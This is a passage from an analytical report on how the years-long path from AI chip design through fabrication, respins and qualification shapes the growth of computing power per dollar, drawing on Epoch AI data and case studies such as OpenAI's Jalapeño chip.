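# How delays between chip design and deployment shape the growth of computing power per dollar

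## Computing power per dollar and the path from chip design to working hardware

Companies train and run AI models on AI chips, processors that specialise in doing many multiplications and additions in parallel. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The chips' computing power per dollar has doubled roughly every two to two and a half years over the past two decades, and it has probably grown somewhat faster since 2023.

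Before a better chip design can noticeably lower the cost of computing, engineers have to finish and check it, a factory has to make the chip, data centres have to install it, and buyers have to purchase enough of it to matter beside the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had already shipped by late 2025. This takes years, whereas a software improvement can run on nearly every existing chip almost at once. The difference is hard to notice while progress is steady, but it matters much more if progress suddenly speeds up, for instance because AI systems take over the research.

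### Price-performance and its three versions

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's FLOP/s is how many of these it performs per second. Price-performance means computing power per dollar, and researchers usually calculate it by dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s, taken from its specification sheet, by its purchase price. A chip's price alone is a poor guide to its price-performance. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but Epoch AI estimates that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

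FLOP/s per dollar measures the computing speed a dollar buys, but developers ultimately want a quantity of computation, measured in FLOP per dollar. Converting one to the other requires assumptions about how long the chip lasts and how heavily its owner uses it. By Epoch AI's estimates, an average dollar of chip spending at the end of 2025 bought about 1.75 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic. If, for illustration, the chip runs for four years at 40% of its peak, that dollar yields roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings. Both measures grow at the same rate if chip lifetimes, utilisation and the ratio of those other costs to hardware spending stay constant, so most growth studies use the simpler one, FLOP/s per dollar.

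Growth rates below are either annual percentages or doubling times. Something that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, so it doubles every 1.7 years at 49% annual growth and every 2.4 years at 33%.

Price-performance also depends on which chips are counted. *Best available* price-performance describes the best chip on sale, *average purchased* covers all chips bought in a given period, and *installed* covers all chips now in use, including old ones. On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 in the last quarter of 2025, while all chips bought that quarter averaged 2.3. Part of that gap is an artefact of Epoch AI pricing Google's chips close to cost. All the chip sales that Epoch AI recorded from 2023 to 2025 together give about 1.6, which is a fair estimate of the installed figure if owners have retired few of those chips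 and chips from before 2023 are too few to matter. The installed figure would be further behind if the stock were older, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025, so most of it is new.

Each new generation opens the gap again. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recognised no revenue from its newest platform, Vera Rubin, up to July 2026. In the next quarter, Rubin brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, as Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). So the best available computing power per dollar can jump on the day a chip goes on sale, while more than four fifths of Nvidia's data-centre revenue still comes from other products.

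### From a design to a running chip

A chip starts as a list of requirements. Engineers at a design company such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon plan the architecture, meaning the main blocks of the circuit and the connections between them, and describe its logic in abstract form. They use specialised software to turn that description into a physical layout. Meanwhile, engineers verify the design by simulating it, scanning its code for errors and formally proving some parts of the logic, because a mistake costs far more to fix once manufacturing has begun. They design the chip for a specific process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 3 nm or 2 nm, using technical data from the factory. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

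Tape-out is when the designer sends the finished layout to the manufacturer. For nearly all leading AI chips, the manufacturer is TSMC, which does most of its production in Taiwan. Mask makers first turn the layout into photomasks, which work rather like stencils. A factory called a fab then makes the chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines deposit a layer of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask and etch away part of the material underneath. They repeat this layer by layer, through hundreds of steps. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The wafer cycle time is how long a wafer takes to go through all the steps, and the yield is the share of chips on it that work. If the first chips have a serious fault, the designer may need a respin,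 which is a corrected version with new masks and another pass through the fab.

After fabrication, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies and tests them. Those that pass go into advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and stacks of fast memory into one unit. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of that memory, and late in 2025 its supply was perhaps the tightest constraint on the whole chain. The packaged chips undergo final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, and contract manufacturers build them into boards and servers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly, testing and packaging, and lists long manufacturing lead times among the company's risks. Cloud companies do most of the installation, for which they need buildings with power and cooling ready. Nvidia named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle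 among the first to deploy Rubin. Google and Amazon also design chips of their own and run the data centres that house them.

### How fast price-performance has grown

An older Epoch AI study merged two datasets covering 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It fitted an exponential trend to their FLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic and found a doubling time of 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for milestone machine-learning systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the small sample left a wide interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI also suspected that laboratories had been shifting their spending to better GPUs, which would make the trend steeper without any faster progress in the hardware. For the GPUs with the highest FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time was longer,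 at 2.95 years.

Every GPU model counts once in that study, whether it sold in the millions or hardly at all. Epoch AI's 2026 series fixes this by following the money. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI took 24 kinds of chip and calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units of *i* sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip *i* × units of *i* sold)

which weights each chip by the dollars that buyers spent on it. The TPU v6e barely moves the average, for all its cost-effectiveness, because it took less than $2 billion of the roughly $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Over the whole period the average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment it is 45%. Epoch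 AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard, still gave 49% as the current figure on 5 November 2026.

Epoch AI measures computing power in bit-operations per second, which are a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and lately 4 bits, and a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second each time the number of bits halves. Counting operations alone would treat each halving as a doubling of hardware performance. In bit-operations, 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers equals 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

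Multiplying speed by the number of bits is an imperfect adjustment, because halving the bits doesn't always double a chip's speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026), lists Nvidia's B300 at 4,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 14,000 trillion in 4-bit, which is 3.1 times as fast. Multiplied by the bits, the same chip scores 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. Epoch AI's rating for the GB300, the product built around that GPU, appears to use the 4-bit figure. The GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025, so rating it at 8 bits would cut that quarter's average by nearly a fifth. The 4-bit speed also helps only developers who can use it. Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to spread widely in past cycles, which is itself a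 small deployment delay.

Average purchased price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation displaced its predecessor. The fitted line gives annual growth of 49%, but the first and last quarters alone imply about 40%. The data cover less than three years and include only one big change of generation. Resampling the quarters can't show what the estimate would have been with two such changes or none, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

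The estimates are also limited by how they define performance and price. Peak specifications are theoretical maxima, so they can overstate performance in real workloads, which often wait for memory or for data from other chips. They can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so a count of peak operations can miss improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's prices cover the card or module but not servers, networks, buildings or electricity. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, it uses what customers pay, including the designer's margin. For Google and Amazon, which did not sell their chips directly in those years, it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which makes their chips look cheaper than an outside buyer would have found them. This affects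 the average level of price-performance more than its growth, though a shift in market share towards or away from Google would change the average even if the chips stayed the same.

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit performance rose by 62.3% a year, release prices by 14.8%, and performance per dollar by 40.8%. In 32-bit arithmetic, performance per dollar rose by 31.3% a year. These growth rates are two to three percentage points lower for the top GPU of each year, since the best chips also have the highest prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal prices, so their 40.8% should be compared with Epoch AI's 45%, which is close, rather than with the 49%. However, the 16-bit trend includes some one-time gains. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and special units for multiplying matrices in 2017, which together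 raised the 16-bit performance of the top GPUs roughly tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object for a similar reason to popular growth figures that compare 16-bit performance on an old chip with 4-bit performance on a new one, and find that these figures are nearly twice as high as their own.

A cruder check uses whole machines. Epoch AI reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their cost every thirteen. Dividing performance growth by cost growth shows that performance per dollar has grown about 33% a year, doubling every 2.4 years.

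| Estimate | Chips | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 470 models, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs | 26 models, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, best FLOP/s per dollar each month | 57 models, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
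| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, purchased chips | 24 kinds, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

A long-run growth rate of 30% to 40% a year looks like a safe estimate. The 49% figure is the best available estimate of the yearly growth in computing power per dollar that buyers got between 2023 and 2025, but part of it probably comes from buyers catching up with a new generation of chips after more than a year of buying the old one. Epoch AI's own overview from November 2026 still gives a doubling about every 2.5 years across chip generations and places Blackwell on that trend.

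### Hardware's part in effective compute

Better hardware is one of several ways to get a bigger training run. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, breaks the total down like this:

effective compute in a training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the FLOP, software efficiency has doubled, and the developer gains exactly as much as from a doubling of the physical computation. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add:

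g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

(This holds exactly for continuous growth rates, the logarithms of the yearly factors. With ordinary percentages one multiplies the yearly factors instead.)

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the physical computation in frontier training runs has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5 times a year. This implies that FLOP per dollar has grown about 1.4 times a year (5 ÷ 3.5), which roughly agrees with the chip data even though the periods and the definition of cost differ. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in computation, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

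Hardware accounts for an even smaller share of the fall in the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a frontier model has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Chips that improve by 49% a year can account for about a quarter of a fivefold fall, again on a logarithmic scale, and about a sixth of a tenfold one. Better software and market forces must account for the rest.

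The FLOP per dollar in Davidson's equation must refer to chips that developers can use, because a design still in verification contributes nothing to next month's training run. Davidson's full growth model therefore includes a hardware adoption delay, the time between a research result and leading chips that use it. This accounts for manufacturers sometimes having to upgrade their fabs or build new ones first. The model also tracks the stock of existing chips separately from each year's production.

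### A delay is not a growth rate

It is tempting to think that a long path from design to data centre must mean slow growth. It need not. Suppose the price-performance of the best design that engineers know how to make is P(t), and that every improvement reaches buyers after a fixed delay of L years. Buyers at time t then get P(t − L). If P grows steadily at a continuous rate g, so that P(t) = P₀e^(gt), this works out as

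P(t − L) = e^(−gL) × P(t)

If computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g and the delay between design and deployment stays at L years, buyers are always behind by a factor of e^(gL), but what they buy still improves at the rate g. With growth of 49% a year and a delay of three years, the newest designs offer about 3.3 times as much computing power per dollar as the chips on sale, which still get 49% better every year. A designer can launch a new generation annually even when each one takes three or four years to develop, because different teams work on successive generations at the same time. The interval between launches is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to get from design to working hardware.

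When research speeds up, buyers see no change until L years later, because the growth rate they experience at time t is the rate research had at time t − L. Suppose again that the delay is three years, and that in January 2030 AI systems start to do most of the research and the price-performance of new designs, which had been growing by 49% a year, begins to quadruple every year. By January 2033 the newest designs have 64 times the price-performance of those from January 2030. Buyers are only then getting the January 2030 designs, and their own price-performance has risen over those three years by the same factor of 3.3 as in earlier three-year periods. From then on it also quadruples every year, provided research has kept up its pace. If research itself needs the better chips, the delay also holds back each round of feedback, and the speed-up in research may not follow this pattern.

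All of this assumes that the delay L is constant. If L changes, buyers see a growth rate of g × (1 − dL/dt), where dL/dt is the change in the delay per year. Cutting the delay from three years to two over one year would give buyers two years of improvement in that year, a factor of 2.2 at the 49% rate. AI that sped up verification or factory construction could produce such a jump without improving any design, but each reduction gives a one-time gain, and the delay cannot fall below zero.

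## Designing a chip

Designing a large AI chip usually takes one and a half to three years, and AI has already begun to shorten this. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the usual time to tape-out at 18 to 36 months and the cost at more than $400 million, for a team of hundreds who typically start from an existing design. The paper comes from Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design and so has some incentive to give a high figure. But *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum, also describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading AI chip.

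### The stages before tape-out

A project begins with planning and architecture. The team decides what the chip is for, sets targets for speed, power use and area, and divides the area among the main blocks. It runs simulations to find out, for example, whether more memory would help more than extra arithmetic units. Engineers then write the circuit description in a language that looks much like program code. They call this description register-transfer-level code, or RTL, because it specifies how data moves between the chip's registers (small storage elements) on each tick of the clock. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), custom work makes up only 20% to 30% of the RTL in most modern designs, and the rest comes from earlier projects or from suppliers of ready-made blocks.

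To verify the RTL in simulation, engineers feed it millions of random but legal inputs and compare its outputs with those of a reference model. A full round can include tens of thousands of test cases. In formal verification, software tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input, and produces a counterexample if the property fails. Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70% of total project effort.

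The team then freezes the RTL and accepts only bug fixes after that. In physical design, software converts the RTL into logic gates, places them on the die and routes the wires between them. Every signal has to arrive within one clock cycle. On advanced process nodes, wires account for more of the delay than transistors, so engineers can't be sure a circuit is fast enough until they know where its parts will go. The last stage before tape-out is signoff, when engineers check the finished layout for timing, power use and compliance with the factory's manufacturing rules.

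Some of this work can overlap. Engineers can verify one block while colleagues still write another, and programmers can start on the chip's software by running the design on emulators. But the final layout needs frozen RTL, signoff needs the final layout, and the mask makers need a design that has passed signoff. Engineers may also have to return to earlier steps. A bug may force them to change the architecture, and a signal that arrives too late may force them to rewrite RTL they had already verified.

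Companies seldom publish how long each stage takes. Futurum says only that architecture, RTL, verification, timing and physical design each take several months. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) uses a hypothetical division of a chip project that would split a two-year design phase into about 5 months for specification and RTL, 12 for verification and debugging, and 7 for integration and physical checks. These figures fit the general view that verification takes longest, though they are not industry averages.

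### What a new design gains on the same process node

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that the speed at which a single Nvidia GPU could run AI models had risen about a thousandfold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing processes and 2 to sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for only 13% of the total.

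That breakdown probably overstates the future gains available from design. It describes speed per chip, and chips became much more expensive over those years. The factor of 16 came from moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, so it shrinks to 4 when measured in bit-operations. Complex instructions helped because a chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, and an instruction that triggers hundreds of multiplications spreads that energy across all of them. Once this overhead is small, reducing it further saves little. Sparsity helps only when a model has enough zeros in the right pattern.

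Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations are close to a natural experiment, because both use versions of the same 5 nm-class TSMC process. The H100, a Hopper chip, has one processor die with a specified peak of about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The B300, a Blackwell chip, spreads its 4,500 trillion over two dies, which is only 14% more per die. In 4-bit arithmetic, it reaches 7,000 trillion per die. That is 3.5 times the H100's 8-bit figure, or 1.8 times in bit-operations. So most of the gain in peak arithmetic per die came from hardware for a lower precision. (Blackwell also improved memory and networking, which these figures leave out.)

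Chips from 2026 have not repeated that step. The headline speeds of Nvidia's Rubin and OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom, are still for 4-bit operations. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists Rubin at 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second per die, 2.5 times as many as the B300. But Rubin draws 900 to 1,150 watts per die, against about 700 for the B300, so it performs only 1.5 to 1.9 times as many operations per watt. Rubin also uses a newer 3 nm-class process, and the specifications don't show how much of the gain per watt comes from the process and how much from the design.

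Lowering precision further will probably bring smaller gains than it has so far. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so developers would have to find ways to keep their models accurate with such coarse numbers.

Chips can also improve in ways that peak arithmetic doesn't measure. Jalapeño and Rubin have dies of similar size on the same process node, and Jalapeño's peak is 23% lower, at 13.4 quadrillion operations per second. Yet Shan and colleagues found that the two systems produce almost the same number of output tokens (pieces of text) per dollar of total cost, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. They estimate that this technique cuts the cost per token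 by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño could be well ahead once OpenAI adds it.

If that holds up, a better design can give users severalfold better price-performance on the same node, mainly by reducing the time the arithmetic units spend waiting for data. But part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from Broadcom taking a smaller profit margin than Nvidia, not from engineering. OpenAI also supplied the performance figures. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in the laboratory but did not run their full suite, and the tests did not include the long, multi-step conversations typical of AI agents. The software for both chips was immature, so the comparison may change.

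### What AI has shortened so far

Jalapeño, a chip developed by OpenAI and Broadcom, is the strongest evidence that AI can speed up chip design, because it has been physically made. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the companies had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development cycle for any high-performance chip of this kind. Engineering samples were already running AI models in the laboratory. A summary line in the announcement says "from design to production", but the main text says tape-out, and the chip was not yet in production.

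The nine months also leave out the earliest work. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by OpenAI's engineers, says the nine months ran from the first RTL to tape-out, and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after OpenAI began hiring the team. Including architecture work, Jalapeño therefore took somewhere between 12 and 16 months. Against the 18 to 24 months that Futurum considers fast, OpenAI and Broadcom saved between two months and a year. That is impressive for a first chip, but a smaller saving than a comparison of nine months with two or three years suggests.

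OpenAI used its models in several stages. Richard Ho, who leads its hardware programme, said that his engineers run hundreds of AI agents overnight on verification, timing and reducing circuit area. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure, adjust the design tools' settings and try again. ServeTheHome reports that the team could make major changes up to the day of the RTL freeze, and that the chip's matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication, ended up 10% smaller than a human-designed baseline. In a later publication, from November 2026, OpenAI confirms that the finished chip contains circuits optimised by its models, and describes similar work with AMD on AMD's hardware.

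It is hard to tell how much of the saved time is due to AI, because no comparable team designed the same chip without it. OpenAI says AI accelerated parts of the design, but it also credits close work between its hardware and software teams and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* adds that Broadcom reuses much of its own logic from one customer's chip to the next, and Futurum notes that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging. OpenAI's second generation will be a somewhat better test, although by then the team will have more experience as well as better models.

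Jalapeño also shows how much work remains after tape-out. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company was still qualifying the chip for production that August and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect most of the scheduled output only towards the end of 2027, two years after tape-out.

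Nvidia has automated a much narrower task, adapting a standard cell library for each new manufacturing process. The library is a collection of small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that layout software uses as building blocks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, Dally said that adapting 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight engineers about ten months. An AI system called NB-Cell, which learns by trial and error, now does it overnight on one GPU.

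The result is a library, which engineers still have to use in designing a chip. It saves 80 months of engineers' work but may save much less calendar time. If a team used to adapt the library while colleagues worked on the architecture, this work may have delayed the chip by less than ten months. Nvidia also makes this saving only when it moves to a new process. Dally still describes verification as the "long pole" in the schedule, meaning the task that determines how long the whole project takes, and says that AI is a long way from designing chips without human input.

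Design Conductor 2.0, Verkor's AI agent, covers many more stages but works on far smaller designs. Krishna and colleagues gave it about a page of instructions and the description of TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while generating text. In about 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, wrote the RTL, tested it and produced a physical layout for VerTQ, an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units. The first version, five months earlier, needed very precise specifications and built only a simple processor.

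Nobody has manufactured VerTQ. The agent laid it out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture, at a clock speed of 125 MHz. Krishna and colleagues estimate that it would occupy 5.7 mm² on TSMC's 16 nm process, less than a hundredth of the area of a large AI processor die. The agent left out all error handling, as instructed. Because it lacked simulation servers, it could test a complete language model only with a context of 64 tokens, whereas actual use may involve tens of thousands. Its tests did catch a faulty approximation in its circuit for computing exponentials, which it then fixed. Krishna and colleagues found that human review was the main bottleneck, since engineers still had to understand and approve the agent's work.

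OpenAI and Synopsys plan to automate more of chip design by building a model that operates the design tools itself, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026). Synopsys is one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software.

### How much time faster design can save

Suppliers of design software advertise much larger speedups than Jalapeño's. Wang cites Synopsys's figure of up to 50 times for the time to verified RTL in one demonstration, and Cadence's example of a checking loop that shrank from five weeks to less than a day. These figures refer to selected tasks, and the companies chose the baselines. To find out what such gains do to a whole project, Wang adds up the time that would remain in each stage:

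R = h + Σ (share of time in stage *i* ÷ speedup in stage *i*)

R is the new project time as a fraction of the old project time. The stages' shares of the old time add up to 1, and h is the extra time engineers spend managing and approving the faster work. A stage that took 20% of the old time and becomes twice as fast contributes 0.10 to R.

Wang's central scenario, for a chip carried through to a qualified die, looks like this:

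| Stage | Share of original time | Assumed speedup | Time left, as share of original project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 4 | 3.8% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2 | 17.5% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 | 16.0% |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03 | 19.4% |
| Testing and qualification of the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 | 8.3% |
| Extra management and approval (h) | – | – | 3.0% |
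| Total | 100% | 1.47 | 68.0% |

With Wang's hypothetical inputs, the project takes 32% less time. Wang did not measure the shares or estimate the speedups from data, and offers the result as a conditional scenario for roughly 2027 to 2031. The saving is 14% with more cautious speedups and 50% with very optimistic ones.

The calculation still shows which speedups save the most time. Making verification twice as fast saves 17.5% of the project's time, while making specification and RTL four times as fast saves only 11.3%. AI that writes RTL instantly would therefore save less time than AI that halves verification time.

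The formula also gives the maximum speedup from design automation. If AI did all the work before tape-out instantly and needed no extra management, while fabrication and qualification took as long as before, only those two stages would contribute to the project's length. With Wang's shares, they take 30% of the original time, so R = 0.30 and the project is 1 ÷ 0.30 = 3.3 times as fast. If the extra 3% for management remains, the maximum falls to 3.0.

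Jalapeño's schedule suggests that as chip design gets faster, there is less to gain from speeding it up further. The team took about 16 months to reach tape-out. By late August 2026, another nine months had passed, 36% of the total so far, and qualification was still under way. Even if OpenAI had designed the chip instantly, it would have reached the same point at most 2.8 times as fast.

Wang's formula assumes the stages run one after another, so it can be wrong in either direction when they overlap. Speeding up a task saves no time if the project was waiting for something else. But AI that shortens the loop between layout and RTL may remove whole rounds of rework, which a fixed share for each stage can't represent.

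The amount of work may also change. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the effort per chip rises by 25% a year (1.5 ÷ 1.2), so a one-time doubling of productivity would offset only about three years of that growth. Companies can also use faster tools to design better chips. If engineers test ten times as many circuits in the same nine months, the chip reaches buyers no sooner, but it may have better price-performance.

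If companies use the whole benefit to finish designs sooner, a three-year project takes two years in Wang's central scenario, and buyers get a one-time gain of about a year's progress.

### Respins

Wang argues that the largest saving may come from avoiding repeated trips through the factory. Wong and colleagues note that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production and that each new version adds months to the schedule. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a full set of masks for a 2 nm process at more than $30 million. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey by the Wilson Research Group in which only 14% of chip projects had a first version good enough to go into production, and 75% finished behind schedule. A supplier of design software sponsored the survey, the companies reported their own results, and the sample includes many kinds of chip besides large AI processors.

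Wang writes the expected time to delivery as

E[delivery time] = E[time for the first pass] + Σ P(event *k*) × E[extra delay if event *k* happens]

where each event is a particular kind of rework or respin. Wang gives no probabilities or delays for it, but an example shows the sizes involved. Suppose that a project takes 30 months without a respin, that a respin adds six months, and that 86% of projects need exactly one. The expected delay from respins is then 0.86 × 6 = 5.2 months. With Wang's shares, specification and RTL take 15% of the 30 months, or 4.5 months. Avoiding all respins would save more time than writing the specification and RTL instantly.

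The comparison is closer under more realistic assumptions. Making specification and RTL four times as fast would save 3.4 months. To save as much by preventing respins, engineers would have to reduce the probability of one from 86% to 30%, and neither Jalapeño nor Design Conductor shows that AI can do that. A verification step that took an extra month but reduced the probability of a respin by 25 percentage points would still save, on average, a net half month and a quarter of the cost of a mask set.

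Faster drafting could also make respins more likely. Wang describes an AI assistant that misreads an ambiguous requirement, then writes both the RTL and the tests to match its misreading, so the wrong design passes. Running more agents doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same misunderstanding. Wang therefore recommends that the agent writing the RTL not be able to change the tests and constraints that determine whether the design passes.

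A respin can be worthwhile even when the first chip works. Jalapeño's first silicon worked well enough to run several large language models, but OpenAI still ordered a second version. Shan and colleagues report that this version was in the fab in August 2026 and delivers about 25% more performance per watt. Programmers could work with the first version in the meantime. A company in this position can ship the chip it has or wait for a better one, and AI that finds improvements faster makes waiting more attractive.

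## From finished design to volume shipments

Customers wait about a year after a design is finished before they can buy the chip in volume, even if the factory already runs the process node. OpenAI's Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and Futurum puts the start of gigawatt-scale deployment at the end of 2026. Nvidia's Rubin was in the fab by August 2025 and began shipping a year later. Most of that year goes into physical steps that have to happen in order. The fab needs a mask before it can print each layer, and engineers can't test a chip until the fab has made one.

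### From tape-out to first silicon

A foundry, a company like TSMC that manufactures other companies' designs, starts with the masks. Light spreads when it meets a mask, which blurs or distorts very small shapes, so software alters the shapes in advance to keep the printed pattern close to the layout. A mask shop then writes the altered patterns onto the masks, inspects them and repairs defects. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI chip, estimates that the whole job takes two to three months for a leading-edge node. The proposal promotes its own repetitive layout as needing less mask computation, so its figure for ordinary chips may be too high.

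Fabricating the wafers takes longer than making the masks. Wong and colleagues estimate three to four months. Wang cites 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, for wafer cycle time, which is about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Cycle time includes both processing and waiting for machines to become free.

However, Wong and colleagues say that the first chips typically arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, which looks too short to make the masks and then run a full wafer cycle. Two practices probably explain most of the gap. The designer can pay for a hot lot, a small batch of wafers that goes to the front of the line at every machine, which saves several weeks. The fab can also start on the bottom layers while the mask shop finishes the masks for the upper ones. Eight weeks still seems optimistic for a large AI chip, since Rubin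 took at least nine, counting only from the day Nvidia said it was in the fab.

After a packaging plant assembles a few samples, engineers power them up, run the software they prepared on emulators and look for faults. They can work around some faults in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. For a wiring fault, they can cut and reconnect wires on a finished chip with a focused ion beam. This is slow and repairs only one chip at a time, but it lets them test a correction before the company pays for new masks.

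If the chip needs a respin, the delay depends mostly on which layers change. Engineers call the first version A0. Version A1 typically changes only some of the wiring and needs only a few new masks. For version B0, the team goes back through design and verification and usually needs a full mask set.

Wiring faults are also quicker to correct because a fab builds a chip's transistors first and then adds the wires on top. The fab can hold some wafers back once the transistors are done and, if A1 changes only the wires, finish them with the new masks. B0 changes the transistors, so it has to start from bare silicon. Wafers held at the halfway point of a 20-week cycle would be finished ten weeks sooner than new ones.

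### Qualification and production tests

Chips go through several kinds of test after fabrication, and Wang warns against lumping them together. In bring-up and characterisation, engineers check whether the design works with real software and across the full range of voltages and temperatures. Reliability qualification tests whether chips survive long use. Both come before volume shipments and mostly need to be done once per version. Production tests, by contrast, check every chip for manufacturing defects.

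AI can help with characterisation, for example by choosing the next test or finding the cause of a failure in the logs. Reliability tests are harder to shorten. Wong and colleagues report that high-temperature stress tests usually run for 72 to 168 hours, and for up to 1,000 hours (about six weeks) in aerospace and automotive uses. Testing more chips at once gives better statistics but doesn't shorten the tests, which already use heat to make the chips age faster.

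Shortening production tests may save more time. Wang describes an exploratory study at the chipmaker NXP that proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the test items for some devices. The time saved could be much smaller, since some items take far longer than others. Dropping the wrong tests would also send defective chips to customers, and a defective AI chip means a fault in an expensive server.

Buyers then have to validate the servers. According to a 2025 article from @Scale, an engineering conference, Meta puts new data-centre hardware through separate rounds of engineering, design and production validation before mass production. Much of this can happen while the chip is being qualified, if the designer supplies early samples. But a delayed server can still hold up a chip that is ready. In July 2026, Shilov noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Nvidia's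 chief executive, Jensen Huang, had confirmed the production plans for Rubin but had not addressed rumours that a later rack design, Kyber, would slip from 2027 to 2028.

### How long a large order takes

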